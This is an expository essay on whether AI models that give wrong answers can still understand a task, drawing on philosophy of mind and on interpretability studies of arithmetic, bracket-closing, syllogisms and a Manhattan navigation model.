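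Le Corre and colleagues therefore gave both tasks to the same 50 children, aged two to four, all of whom could recite the number words up to six. If children understood counting but failed the harder task because of its difficulty, they should have passed the easier one. The table shows what happened when children correctly counted four to eight stickers and then said how many there were.

| Most toys the child could reliably give | Children who counted correctly and then gave an answer at least once | Answers that matched the count |
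|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 7 | – |
| One | 3 of 7 | 0% |
| Two | 4 of 10 | 6% |
| Three or four | 5 of 11 | 68% |
| Every number up to six | 15 of 15 | 99% |

The low percentages come from a handful of children who gave only one or two such answers each, but other results are consistent with them. None of the 24 children in the first three rows met the standard for understanding counting on the easier task. Seven of ten children in the last row always changed the number of toys in the right direction when a correct count showed they had given the wrong number, while 11 of the 19 less advanced children never did.

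The excuse did hold for four of the 11 children who could give three or four toys. They met the standard on the easier task, so the harder task had probably underestimated them. Researchers still disagree about the rest, and some have since argued that children know that the last word in a count gives the number before they can use that knowledge to count out a set. A defence of an inaccurate model needs the same kind of evidence, from easier tests of the same model, because one model's success, like one child's, does not show what another understands.

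### The problem of error

When a system gives the wrong sum, it may not be obvious that it has made an error. The pupil who wrote 1345 for 328 + 917 was following a definite rule, so one could say that the pupil was adding badly or computing a different function perfectly.

Kripke raised this problem alongside the example of quus. Suppose we say that a person means addition by "+" because they tend to give the sum. People also tend to make certain mistakes, so their tendencies as a whole fit a different function that includes those mistakes. The same is true of a machine, whose gears can slip and whose wires can melt. A complete record of its outputs does not show which were malfunctions. The competence argument needs some way to tell malfunctions from correct operation, because it treats wrong answers as failures of an ability to add.

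One reply is that a system that gives wrong answers is still adding, though badly, if it would give the right sums under ideal conditions, with enough memory and no interference. Millière and Rathkopf define competence in a similar way. But it is hard to say which conditions are ideal without simply choosing those in which the system adds correctly. For people, we can use medical standards, by which a fever is abnormal whether or not it affects arithmetic. A trained network has no comparable state of health. If it always gives the same wrong answer to the same sum, there is no passing disturbance to remove. Letting it reason for longer or run code may change the answer, but it is often unclear whether this removes an obstacle or adds an ability.

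One can also appeal to purpose to decide what counts as an error. A calculator that shows 1345 has malfunctioned because its maker designed it to add, and training might similarly give a network a purpose. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) mentions theories on which the job that evolution, learning or training gave an internal state determines what counts as an error. This works fairly well for a small network trained only on correct sums. A language model, however, first learns to predict text. If many people make the same mistake in that text, a model that repeats it has done what its training rewarded. The training data are also finite, so they may fit quus as well as addition. Finally, having a purpose is not enough for understanding, since a network that outputs random digits after training on sums has failed at its purpose and understands nothing.

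The remaining option is to look at the mechanism, but this may not settle the question either. The pupil's only fault is adding old carries again, and one small repair would produce correct addition, so it seems reasonable to call the rule faulty addition. But a machine that multiplies by repeated addition also contains an adder, and nobody would call it a bad adder. A trained network may not even have a single rule to repair. Freeborn cites Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. If several rough rules jointly produce a wrong answer, there may be no fact about which one failed. The same difficulty applies to the idea that a model understands when a sound mechanism controls its output.

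Simplicity can help decide whether some inaccurate models have learned a pattern. Freeborn uses compression to distinguish learning a pattern from memorising. A rule captures a pattern if stating the rule and its exceptions takes less information than listing all the data. The last-digit adding machines from earlier each have 100 possible inputs, and listing a machine's outputs takes about 332 bits. If a machine adds correctly except in ten scattered cases, listing the exceptions takes only about 76 bits, plus a few more for the rule, so it is natural to call the machine an adder that makes ten errors. With 90 exceptions, the list takes about 329 bits, so calling the machine an adder saves almost nothing.

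Compression cannot show that a regular fault is a mistake. For example, "add, then add 1 by mistake" and "compute a + b + 1" are about equally short and describe the same outputs. A model that is inaccurate but invariant usually has a regular fault, so calling it a bad adder requires evidence about its purpose or workings as well as its answers.

### Whether understanding requires truth

Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can understand a subject through false beliefs. Jonathan Kvanvig argues that understanding requires truth, so a person with a coherent but false account of why a war began does not understand why it began. He allows some false beliefs about minor details, but not about the central points.

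Catherine Elgin replies that science relies on useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No real molecules are like that, but the law helps people understand real gases. She also notes that a false theory can be an advance in understanding. Copernicus wrongly thought the planets' orbits were built from circles, but he understood the solar system better than people who thought the Sun went round the Earth.

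According to Chen and colleagues, philosophers on Kvanvig's side answer that when an idealisation helps, the help comes only from the part that is true. For the falling object, the useful part of the formula is the true claim that distance grows with the square of time when friction is negligible, and pretending there is no air just makes the calculation easier.

This dispute is about false beliefs, whereas the competence argument is about failures to use an ability. Someone who knows how to add but misreads a 7 as a 1 has no false belief about addition, so even Kvanvig could say that this person understands it. The pupil's mistake in carrying is harder to excuse, because the rule itself is wrong. Kvanvig's verdict might depend on whether carrying is central to addition or only to one way of writing it down. Elgin's might depend on whether the faulty rule is close enough to the truth to be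 useful, since an answer that is 100 too high might be good enough for a rough estimate but not for a bill.

Tyler Burge's work on concepts allows for more serious mistakes. In an example from 1979, a patient tells a doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis occurs only in joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge argues that the patient had the concept of arthritis all along, since otherwise he would have had no false belief about arthritis for the doctor to correct. Which concept the patient has depends partly on how his community uses the word. This also suggests an answer to Kripke's problem, because the community's practice provides a standard by which unusual answers count as mistakes.

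However, someone can have a concept in this sense without fully understanding it, and Burge describes the patient's understanding as incomplete. The example is also convincing mainly because the patient defers to the doctor. Language models often change their answers when a user objects, but this may only be a tendency to agree with users. A tester could check by also objecting to right answers. If the model gave those up just as readily, the changes would not be evidence that it was deferring to the correct use of the concept.

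### How much error a graded account allows

Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree and defines it in a way that could apply to machines as well as people. A system understands a property of something insofar as it meets four conditions:

- Part of the system works as an adequate model of the thing.
- This internal model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable links connect the internal model to the thing.
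- The system can use the internal model to work out the property, at least approximately.

For an adding network, the links include the steps that turn two numbers into the network's input and its output into a number.

One of Freeborn's tests for memorisation is a kind of invariance test. The system's predictions should stay roughly the same, and roughly correct, when irrelevant features change. Freeborn regards this stability as necessary but not sufficient for understanding.

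A small network in the same study illustrates the difference between memorising and understanding. It was trained on addition modulo 113, using a random 60 per cent of all ordered pairs. It soon got nearly all of those pairs right but did badly on the others, and only much later in training did it become, quite suddenly, nearly perfect on both. A network that had only memorised would be right about 60 per cent of the time overall and, on Freeborn's account, would not understand the sums at all. The swap test would show that it had only memorised, because it would have seen just one of the two orders for about 48 per cent of pairs of different numbers.

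Freeborn requires the internal model to be adequate for the purpose the system uses it for, and a real pattern to support predictions materially better than chance, but sets no maximum error rate. A machine that computes a + b + 1 might therefore understand the approximate size of large sums, where an error of 1 seldom matters, but it would not understand their last digits, which it always gets wrong.

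One of Freeborn's examples involves a small error of this kind. A network learned from the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, with the geometry of elliptical orbits already built in. It estimated the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle, at 0.096, while the modern figure is about 0.093. Freeborn counts this as approximately tracking the shape of the orbit, but concedes that much of this success may be due to the built-in geometry.

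Because the account applies to one property at a time, it can also separate what an inaccurate system gets right from what it gets wrong. The pupil's rule always gives the correct last two digits, because errors from old carries start in the hundreds column. The pupil might therefore understand how the last two digits of a sum depend on the numbers without understanding how the whole sum depends on them. Freeborn expects many networks to have this kind of "fractured" understanding, with regularities that hold in some places but do not combine into a general rule.

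The account also requires any steps that interpret a system's output to be fixed in advance and run automatically as part of the system. If a product always subtracted 1 from the machine's answer before displaying it, the whole product might understand addition, but the machine gets no credit if a tester subtracts the 1 afterwards. Likewise, the subtracting models get no credit for the correct sign revealed by their internal activity, because information that only an outside analysis can extract is not part of a system's own competence.

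Freeborn therefore supports only a limited version of the competence argument, in which a system can understand despite some errors but must reliably predict the property in question. An ability that almost never affected the output would not count. A defender of the argument could say that reliable prediction under better conditions should be enough, but would then have to explain which conditions are better and why.

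### Right rules and wrong grids

Beger and colleagues tried to measure how often a model has the right idea but gets the wrong answer. They used 480 tasks from ConceptARC, a collection of grid puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. Each task shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. They gave the tasks to three models from 2025, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, both as images and as text that used a digit for each colour.

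The models had to state the rule as well as produce the grid. The researchers then judged by hand whether the rule expressed the intended idea, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or did not fit them. In one text task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated it correctly. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties using the digits for their colours, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples but did not refer to top or bottom. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which did not fit every example.

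The table gives the results when the models could run code.

| Model | Text: correct grids | Text: share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27.2% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 18.6% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With text, o3 and Gemini produced the right grid more often than they stated the intended rule, while Claude stated the rule slightly more often than it produced the right grid. The detailed figures imply that o3 and Claude each stated the rule on about 57 per cent of all text tasks, and Gemini on about 46 per cent. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. The study's best candidates for an inaccurate model that has the concept come from the image tasks where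 a model stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. This happened on about 20 per cent of all image tasks for o3, 19 per cent for Gemini and 10 per cent for Claude.

Many of the failures seem to have come from difficulty with the images. The researchers found signs of visual errors, such as misjudging the size of the grid, in 49 per cent of o3's image tasks, 60 per cent of Claude's and 77 per cent of Gemini's. Running code, which can help a model analyse an image, raised o3's share of correct grids from 5.6 to 29.2 per cent, but the share of tasks on which it stated the intended rule rose only from about 30 to 40 per cent. This suggests that code mainly helped o3 read and draw grids, and that o3 could already find many of the rules without code.

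Producing a large grid may be another obstacle. With text, o3 scored 80 per cent on counting tasks, where the answer is often a single row or column, while people scored 61 per cent. On tasks that required cleaning up a pattern and reproducing the rest of the grid, o3 scored 47 per cent and people 89 per cent. But grid size can't be the whole explanation, because about half of the valid rules the models gave for the clean-up tasks were unintended.

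Some of the unintended rules relied on the digits that stood for colours. To test the effect of this, the researchers gave a newer model, GPT-5.2, the related ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with the digits replaced by symbols such as ! and ?. The choice of symbols should make no difference, but accuracy fell from 77 and 81 per cent in two runs to 63 and 67 per cent. The researchers suspect that training had fitted the model too closely to the usual digits. Unfamiliar symbols might also be harder to process, as in the addition tests that replaced digits with letters. In either case, GPT-5.2 still solved most of the puzzles, so it can't have relied on the digits for all of them.

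These conclusions about concepts depend on whether a model's stated rule is good evidence of how it solved the task. The researchers checked whether each rule matched the model's own grid, whether or not the grid was correct. It did in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model and on whether the task was text or images. But a model could find a grid in one way and then describe it with a different rule that also fits. The meaning of a correct rule with a wrong grid is also disputed, since some researchers see failing to apply a concept that one can explain as a sign of not understanding it.

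Grading the rules also required judgement. When four graders independently classified 192 rules, two graders agreed on 85 per cent of them on average. When each model tried 48 text tasks three times, it gave the same type of rule in all three runs for only 54 to 56 per cent of tasks, although the overall proportions of each type were stable. The results are therefore better evidence of how often a model finds the intended idea than of which concepts it has.

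People solved 73 per cent of the tasks, which they saw as images. About 7 per cent of their correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, far below o3's 27 per cent with text. But the researchers could not classify the rules for a further 19 per cent of people's correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. The wording of the rules also suggests a real difference, since people more often mentioned objects and shapes while the models more often mentioned cells and pixels. People might take more shortcuts if they had to work from grids of digits, but nobody has tested this. The researchers had no rules from people who got the grid wrong, so they could not compare how often people and models have the right idea but give the wrong answer.

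## Sound mechanisms behind wrong answers

A model may not have used the rule it writes down, so researchers have also looked for sound mechanisms in the internal calculations of models that make mistakes. A sound mechanism mirrors the structure of the task and would give reliable answers if it were applied correctly and controlled the output. To show that an inaccurate model contains one, researchers must identify the mechanism, alter it to check that it affects the answer, and explain why the model still gives wrong answers.

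### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small network learned addition modulo 113, in which totals start again from 0 at 113. Like the network in Freeborn's study, it first memorised its training examples, which were 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It became accurate on the other pairs much later, after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training examples). Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

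The finished network represents each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face with 113 hours. To add b to a, one turns the hand to a and then turns it b hours further, and passing the top takes care of starting again from 0. In symbols, the network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the two numbers with standard identities:

- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
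- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The network uses five values of k together (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) because one angle per number would not be enough in practice. With k = 1 alone, an answer that is too high by 1 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. With all five values weighted equally, the right answer scores 1 for each, a total of 5. An answer that is too high by 1 scores about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, a total of about −2.

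Swapping a and b doesn't change these formulas, and adding 1 to a moves the highest score up by one answer. A network that relied only on this mechanism would therefore pass both the swap test and the add-one test.

To check that the network works this way, Nanda and colleagues split its scores into waves of different frequencies, one for each k. The five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network much worse. Removing everything else cut its loss, a measure of error that takes confidence into account, by 70 per cent.

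They then applied the same idea to earlier stages of training. "Restricted loss" measures how well the general mechanism would do alone, by keeping only the five frequencies. "Excluded loss" removes those frequencies and measures how well the rest of the network does on the training pairs, which mostly reflects memorised answers.

| Phase | Epochs | General mechanism alone | The rest, on training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
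|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Poor | Improves | Low |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to improve | Gets worse | Low |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps improving | Levels off | Rises to nearly 100% |

For about 8,000 epochs, the general mechanism was forming while the network still did badly on new sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the poor performance to "noise" from the memorised answers. The training method penalises large internal weights, and the general mechanism needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so further training removed the memorised answers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work, Varma and colleagues used this idea of two competing mechanisms to predict "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalise, then confirmed it experimentally.

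This is weaker evidence of a hidden competence than it may seem, because the mechanism was incomplete for much of that time, and some of the errors may have come from an unfinished adder rather than from interference with a finished one. Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies in the final network and then looked for them in earlier versions, so someone who had only the network from epoch 5,000 could not have used these measures. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes that networks can learn other algorithms for the same task, so that person could not have assumed which one to look for either.

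### Closing brackets

In a fully trained language model, a sound mechanism can persist alongside its competitors. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven models unfinished lines of code such as "print(str(str(454", which needs three closing brackets. All seven were almost always right when the line needed one or two brackets, but many failed when it needed more.

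| Model | Accuracy with three brackets | Accuracy with four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

A language model's components each add to the scores of possible next pieces of text, and the piece with the highest total is the most likely output. Rai and colleagues looked at which of the four possible strings of brackets each component favoured. A component that always favoured four brackets would be right on every four-bracket line without responding to the code, so they counted a component as part of a sound mechanism only if it was at least 70 per cent accurate for more than one of the four strings.

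Few components met this standard. In GPT-2 XL, four of the 1,200 attention heads did. Attention heads bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. One head in CodeLlama was almost 100 per cent accurate for each of the four bracket counts, while the whole model averaged 96 per cent.

Other components can outweigh the reliable heads because the model adds all the contributions together. If the reliable heads add 2 points to the right answer and other components add 3 points to a wrong one, the model gives the wrong answer. Multiplying the reliable heads' contribution by 1.6 would raise it to 3.2 and reverse the result. Rai and colleagues did this with real models, multiplying the most reliable heads' output by between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from zero to about 100 per cent with both three and four brackets. With up to 60 heads strengthened,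 every model reached about 100 per cent on every number of brackets, except GPT-2 Small with four.

The researchers strengthened the same heads regardless of the number of brackets, and accuracy with one and two brackets did not fall, so the change did not just make the models prefer longer strings. On general programming problems, it had little effect on two of the three models tested, and the third improved from about 12 to 17 per cent.

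Rai and colleagues say that their artificial data may have exaggerated the benefit of strengthening heads, because the test lines for each number of brackets differed only in the three-digit number they contained. They also used the right answers to choose which heads to strengthen. No single head in GPT-2 XL met the 70 per cent standard for all four numbers of brackets, so the model's success probably depended on a combination of heads that the researchers had selected. They could not explain why GPT-2 Small did not improve with four brackets, even though it had as many accurate heads for that case as GPT-2 Medium.

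Arithmetic improved less. Strengthening 30 heads raised Pythia's accuracy at multiplication from 14 to 35 per cent and Llama 3's accuracy at addition from 82 to 84 per cent. GPT-2 XL's accuracy stayed at zero for both addition and subtraction. The method can reveal an ability that other components obscure, but it does not make every failing model succeed.

### Logic and plausibility

A model's knowledge of the world can also interfere with its reasoning mechanism. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) studies how GPT-2 Medium completes syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The model succeeds if it gives C a higher probability than B.

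The model's early layers favour B because the conclusion starts with "All A are", just like the premise "All A are B". A head in a later layer detects that B has appeared twice and lowers B's score. Other heads carry the result to the end of the sentence, where C now scores higher than B. To find these parts, Kim and colleagues replaced the second B with a new letter, which breaks the argument. They then restored the original activity in one part of the model at a time and measured how much of the preference for C returned.

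They also replaced the activity of the heads in this circuit with average values, and the model did worse. When they did this to all the other heads instead, the model kept its performance, so the circuit was both necessary and sufficient for the task. The circuit was still necessary when real words replaced the letters, but heads that carry knowledge about the world also affected the answer.

An argument's validity does not depend on its plausibility, so changing an argument's words while keeping its form is another invariance test. "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Therefore, some apples are institutions" is valid, but models are less likely to accept it than a valid argument about edible fruits. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino et al., 2025) reduced this effect by adjusting models'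 internal activity while they judged arguments. The models also became more accurate, so plausibility had been causing some of their errors.

This is less direct evidence of a hidden sound mechanism than the bracket experiments. Kim and colleagues found a circuit that completes arguments, while the later study was about judging them. The circuit also might not be very logical. A rule that only suppressed the repeated term would also favour C after "All A are B. All C are B", although it does not follow that all A are C. Kim and colleagues conclude that the mechanism carries over to other forms of syllogism but does not consist of general, abstract principles of logic.

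### The map of Manhattan

The most detailed dispute about a sound mechanism behind wrong answers concerns models that give directions in Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. They trained models to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far, without showing them a map. One model learned from shortest routes, another from slightly varied shortest routes, and a third from 91 million random walks between the two points.

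All three almost always chose a legal turn, one that follows a real street. But a high rate of legal moves can require very little knowledge. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picked columns at random, without keeping track of the discs, would make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time because the columns are rarely full.

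They therefore designed two stricter tests. The compression test compares two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. The streets ahead are the same, so the model should allow the same continuations after both routes. This is an invariance test in which the irrelevant change is the route already taken. The distinction test measures sensitivity. It compares routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the model allows continuations in one that it rules out in the other, as the true map requires. In both tests, a model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1 per cent.

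The random-walk model was almost perfect at distinction but scored only 0.50 out of 1 for compression. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its routes, some streets pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Adding random errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one, so the model's occasional mistakes do not fully explain these flaws. When the researchers replaced three-quarters of the model's turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, only 51 per cent of its routes were valid.

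Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map". Vafa said in *Does AI understand?*, a 2025 Harvard article, that the model did not have "any kind of conception of Manhattan".

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and reached a very different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged this activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a characteristic pattern. By comparing the model's activity with these patterns, they could tell where the taxi was at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

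To check that the model used the patterns, the researchers tried to "teleport" the taxi by removing the pattern for its intersection and adding the pattern for another. Both intersections were one move from the destination, but each required a different move. After the edit, the model chose the right move for the new intersection in 93 per cent of 200 trials. It never chose that move without the edit, and it did so in 8 per cent of trials when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections.

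The patterns also contain information about the streets. When the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection and then gave the model a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77 per cent of streets, and was among the five that grew most for 93 per cent. Another part of the model's activity, which the researchers call a goal compass, represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, but it reached the most distant destinations 23 per cent of the time instead of 94.

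### Why the directions go wrong

Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the illegal moves to the step that locates the taxi on the map. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections in only 1,600 dimensions, and 90 per cent of the variation between their patterns lies in just 244 dimensions, so the patterns overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak and the noise is high, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger than the correct one, and the model may make a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

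This tends to happen late in a ride when the destination is still far away. The start and destination were typically 32 moves apart in the routes used to draw the map, compared with nine in training. Situations at least 60 moves into a ride and 20 from the destination made up 0.1 per cent of all situations in ordinary rides. In the harder rides, they made up 5.4 per cent of situations and accounted for 57 per cent of the rides that ended in an illegal move. Removing the noise cut the probability of illegal moves by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure.

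These findings also change what a low compression score means. Of 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection, 94 failed the compression test. In all 146 pairs, the model's activity correctly identified the shared intersection after both routes. The failures arose later, during the continuations. A pair passes only if the model allows every turn in 30 continuations, each of which may be more than 80 moves long. If each of 2,500 turns had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of failing, only about 8 per cent of pairs would pass.

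To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes to each intersection the same and moved only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.98 for destinations one to four moves away to 0.17 for the most distant. The model does treat equivalent routes differently, so the test correctly detects a failure of invariance. But this failure does not show that the model mistakes the intersection for two different places.

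The researchers next added the correct position to the model's activity after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, success with detours from 63 to 72 per cent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, because the edit supplied the model's position but not a new map. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. The edit may have been too limited to correct the position fully, or the model may have other faults.

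The table compares the three models. The first three rows come from Vafa and colleagues and the last two from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Varied shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Share of true distinctions detected | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with frequent detours | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| Intersections identified reliably from internal activity | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
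| Next intersection identified correctly from internal activity | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |

The evidence for a good internal map applies only to the random-walk model. Both studies suggest that the other two models have poor maps. However, Vafa and colleagues used a different method and could read the current intersection from those models' activity more than 90 per cent of the time, so the result depends partly on the method.

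The rest of the disagreement is largely about what it means to recover a map. Vafa and colleagues define it by behaviour, requiring that the model be able to produce, from every position, all the routes the streets allow and no others. By that standard, any model that makes illegal turns has failed to some extent, whatever its internal activity represents. They showed that the random-walk model's routes do not fit a single coherent map and that the model is unreliable when forced off course. Beckmann and colleagues showed that it nevertheless contains a largely accurate map and uses it. Both findings can be right, but the further claim that the model had no conception of Manhattan is hard to reconcile with the teleportation results.

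Later models have improved on the original. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a model that also learned to predict its own next internal state. Its compression score was 0.71, and its routes implied a more consistent map.

### A definition based on mechanisms

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, use cases like these to define understanding for AI models. They call the models polyphonic because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. In their view, whether a model understands matters because people need to know when to trust it. A doctor with an unusual case, for example, learns little from a model's average score on other cases and needs to know whether something inside the model makes it likely to be right about this one.

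On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its output comes from a sound mechanism that meets four conditions:

- It is present in the model.
- The case recruits it, which means that it becomes active.
- The case recruits it correctly, so that it works on the right information.
- It is in control of the output.

The mechanism can have several parts, and it can differ from case to case. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the total at around 92 and another computes the last digit, 5. Neither result is enough alone, but together they give 95, so the two pathways could jointly count as a sound mechanism.

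A wrong answer can have several causes, which call for different remedies.

| Cause of the error | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| There is no sound mechanism. | The Manhattan models trained on shortest routes seem to lack a good map. | More basic training |
| The mechanism is inactive. | Llama 3 has rules of thumb for arithmetic that become active only for certain numbers. | Further training to coordinate existing mechanisms |
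| The mechanism is active but misapplied. | The random-walk model uses its map with the wrong position. | Further training to coordinate existing mechanisms |
| Other mechanisms outweigh it. | GPT-2 XL has reliable heads but closes too few or too many brackets. | Further training to coordinate existing mechanisms |
| The model has too little room to calculate. | A model has to answer at once, without intermediate steps. | More steps before answering |

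Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the mechanism behind the output is. Hold is how reliably, over a stated scope, the model activates that mechanism correctly and the mechanism controls the output. For example, one model might have a table of half the sums in a test and always use it, while another has a complete addition procedure that controls only half of its answers. If all their other answers are wrong, both score 50 per cent, but the first has shallow understanding with a firm hold and the second has deeper understanding with a weak hold.

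In the Manhattan experiments, a smaller model trained on random walks did about as well as the large one on most measures of its internal map, but it lost track of its position only a third as often. It completed 96.7 per cent of the harder rides without an illegal move, compared with 91.5 per cent for the large model.

On this account, behavioural tests can still provide evidence. Queloz and Beckmann suggest testing both invariance and sensitivity, but they treat the results as hints, not proof, because one can't tell from an answer, right or wrong, which mechanism produced it. For example, a machine that returns a + b + 1 instead of a + b might contain a working adder followed by a faulty final step, or only a table of wrong answers.

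### What this means for an inaccurate model

On this definition, a wrong answer does not show that a model lacks a competence, because a sound mechanism may be present but inactive, misapplied or outweighed. But an answer expresses understanding only when a sound mechanism controls it. When the random-walk model makes an illegal turn because it has the wrong position, it does not understand what it is doing in that case, even if it understands the streets well enough on most other rides.

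The definition also limits how inaccurate a model with a firm hold can be. If a sound mechanism controls a share h of the model's answers and gets a share s of those right, the model's accuracy must be at least h × s. If h and s are both 90 per cent, accuracy can't be lower than 81 per cent. In a model that is only 20 per cent accurate, a mechanism that is right 95 per cent of the time can control at most 21 per cent of the answers. So a very inaccurate model may contain an excellent mechanism, but that mechanism can't control most of the model's answers over the same scope.

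Someone could object that a mechanism that never controls behaviour is only a potential ability, like a baby's ability to learn French, rather than an actual one, like a silent French speaker's ability to speak it. The speaker will talk when there is a reason to, but GPT-2 XL never closed four brackets correctly on ordinary prompts of the kind that Rai and colleagues used. It did so only after they changed the model. Almost any model could give the right answers after enough changes, so success after a change cannot by itself show that the ability was already there.

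One reply is that the size and content of the change matter. Strengthening ten existing heads adds far less than training a model to close brackets from scratch. By contrast, the modular addition network needed thousands more epochs, which both improved the general mechanism and removed the memorised answers. Queloz and Beckmann cite another small change, by Venhoff and colleagues, who compared a basic language model with a version given further training in reasoning. The basic model could already make moves such as planning, checking and backtracking. A simple program that chose the next move and steered the basic model towards it closed most of the performance gap between the two.

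This reply may show that the mechanism was present, but Queloz and Beckmann's definition also requires it to control the output, so they have to accept much of the objection. GPT-2 XL did not understand what it was doing when it got four brackets wrong, although the same reliable heads may have helped it get one and two brackets right. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as performance under ideal conditions. Someone using that definition could be more generous, but would have to explain why a model with ten strengthened heads is the same model under better conditions and not a repaired one. The random-walk model avoids this difficulty because its map already guides most of its moves, but the model is also usually right.

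## Right behaviour from the wrong mechanism

A model can give right answers without a sound mechanism, and the simplest example is a model that looks up every answer in a table. A model that does have a sound mechanism can still get answers wrong.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all, because they process information differently. His example is a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person could type at every point in an hour's conversation. If its makers copied the replies of a real person, whom Block calls Aunt Bertha, the machine would converse as well as she does, but Block argued that all the intelligence would be hers. He allowed that Martians could be intelligent even if their mechanisms were very different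 from ours, but not a machine that only looks up stored replies.

A table of correct sums would pass the swap test, the add-one test and any other test of addition within its range. A table of wrong sums could also pass the swap test. For any finite set of invariance tests, someone could fill in a table that passes them all.

### The size of the table

The computer scientist Hector Levesque replied in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) that such tables are usually too big to exist. He imagines a person who cannot add, in a room with a book. The person is given lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return the total of each list. One possible book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until they reach the total. This book needs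 an entry for each of the (10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>200</sup> possible lists, which is far more than the number of atoms in the universe. Levesque puts that number at about 10<sup>100</sup>, though more usual estimates are nearer 10<sup>80</sup>.

The table would be too large even if it ignored order and stored each set of numbers only once. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible orders, so about 4 × 10<sup>181</sup> entries would remain. A partial table with 10<sup>20</sup> entries, about the most that Levesque thought anyone could store in 2009, would have a 1 in 10<sup>180</sup> chance of containing a random list.

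A different book, as short as a pamphlet, could contain the 100 sums of two single digits and instructions for adding up a column, writing down the last digit and carrying the rest. Levesque argues that anyone who memorised this book would know how to add such lists, even if they had never heard of addition. The same is true of a book with the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers, because the person is then adding in base 100, and even of one with the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a person with the ten-digit book would just look up the answer, and Levesque would not call that adding.

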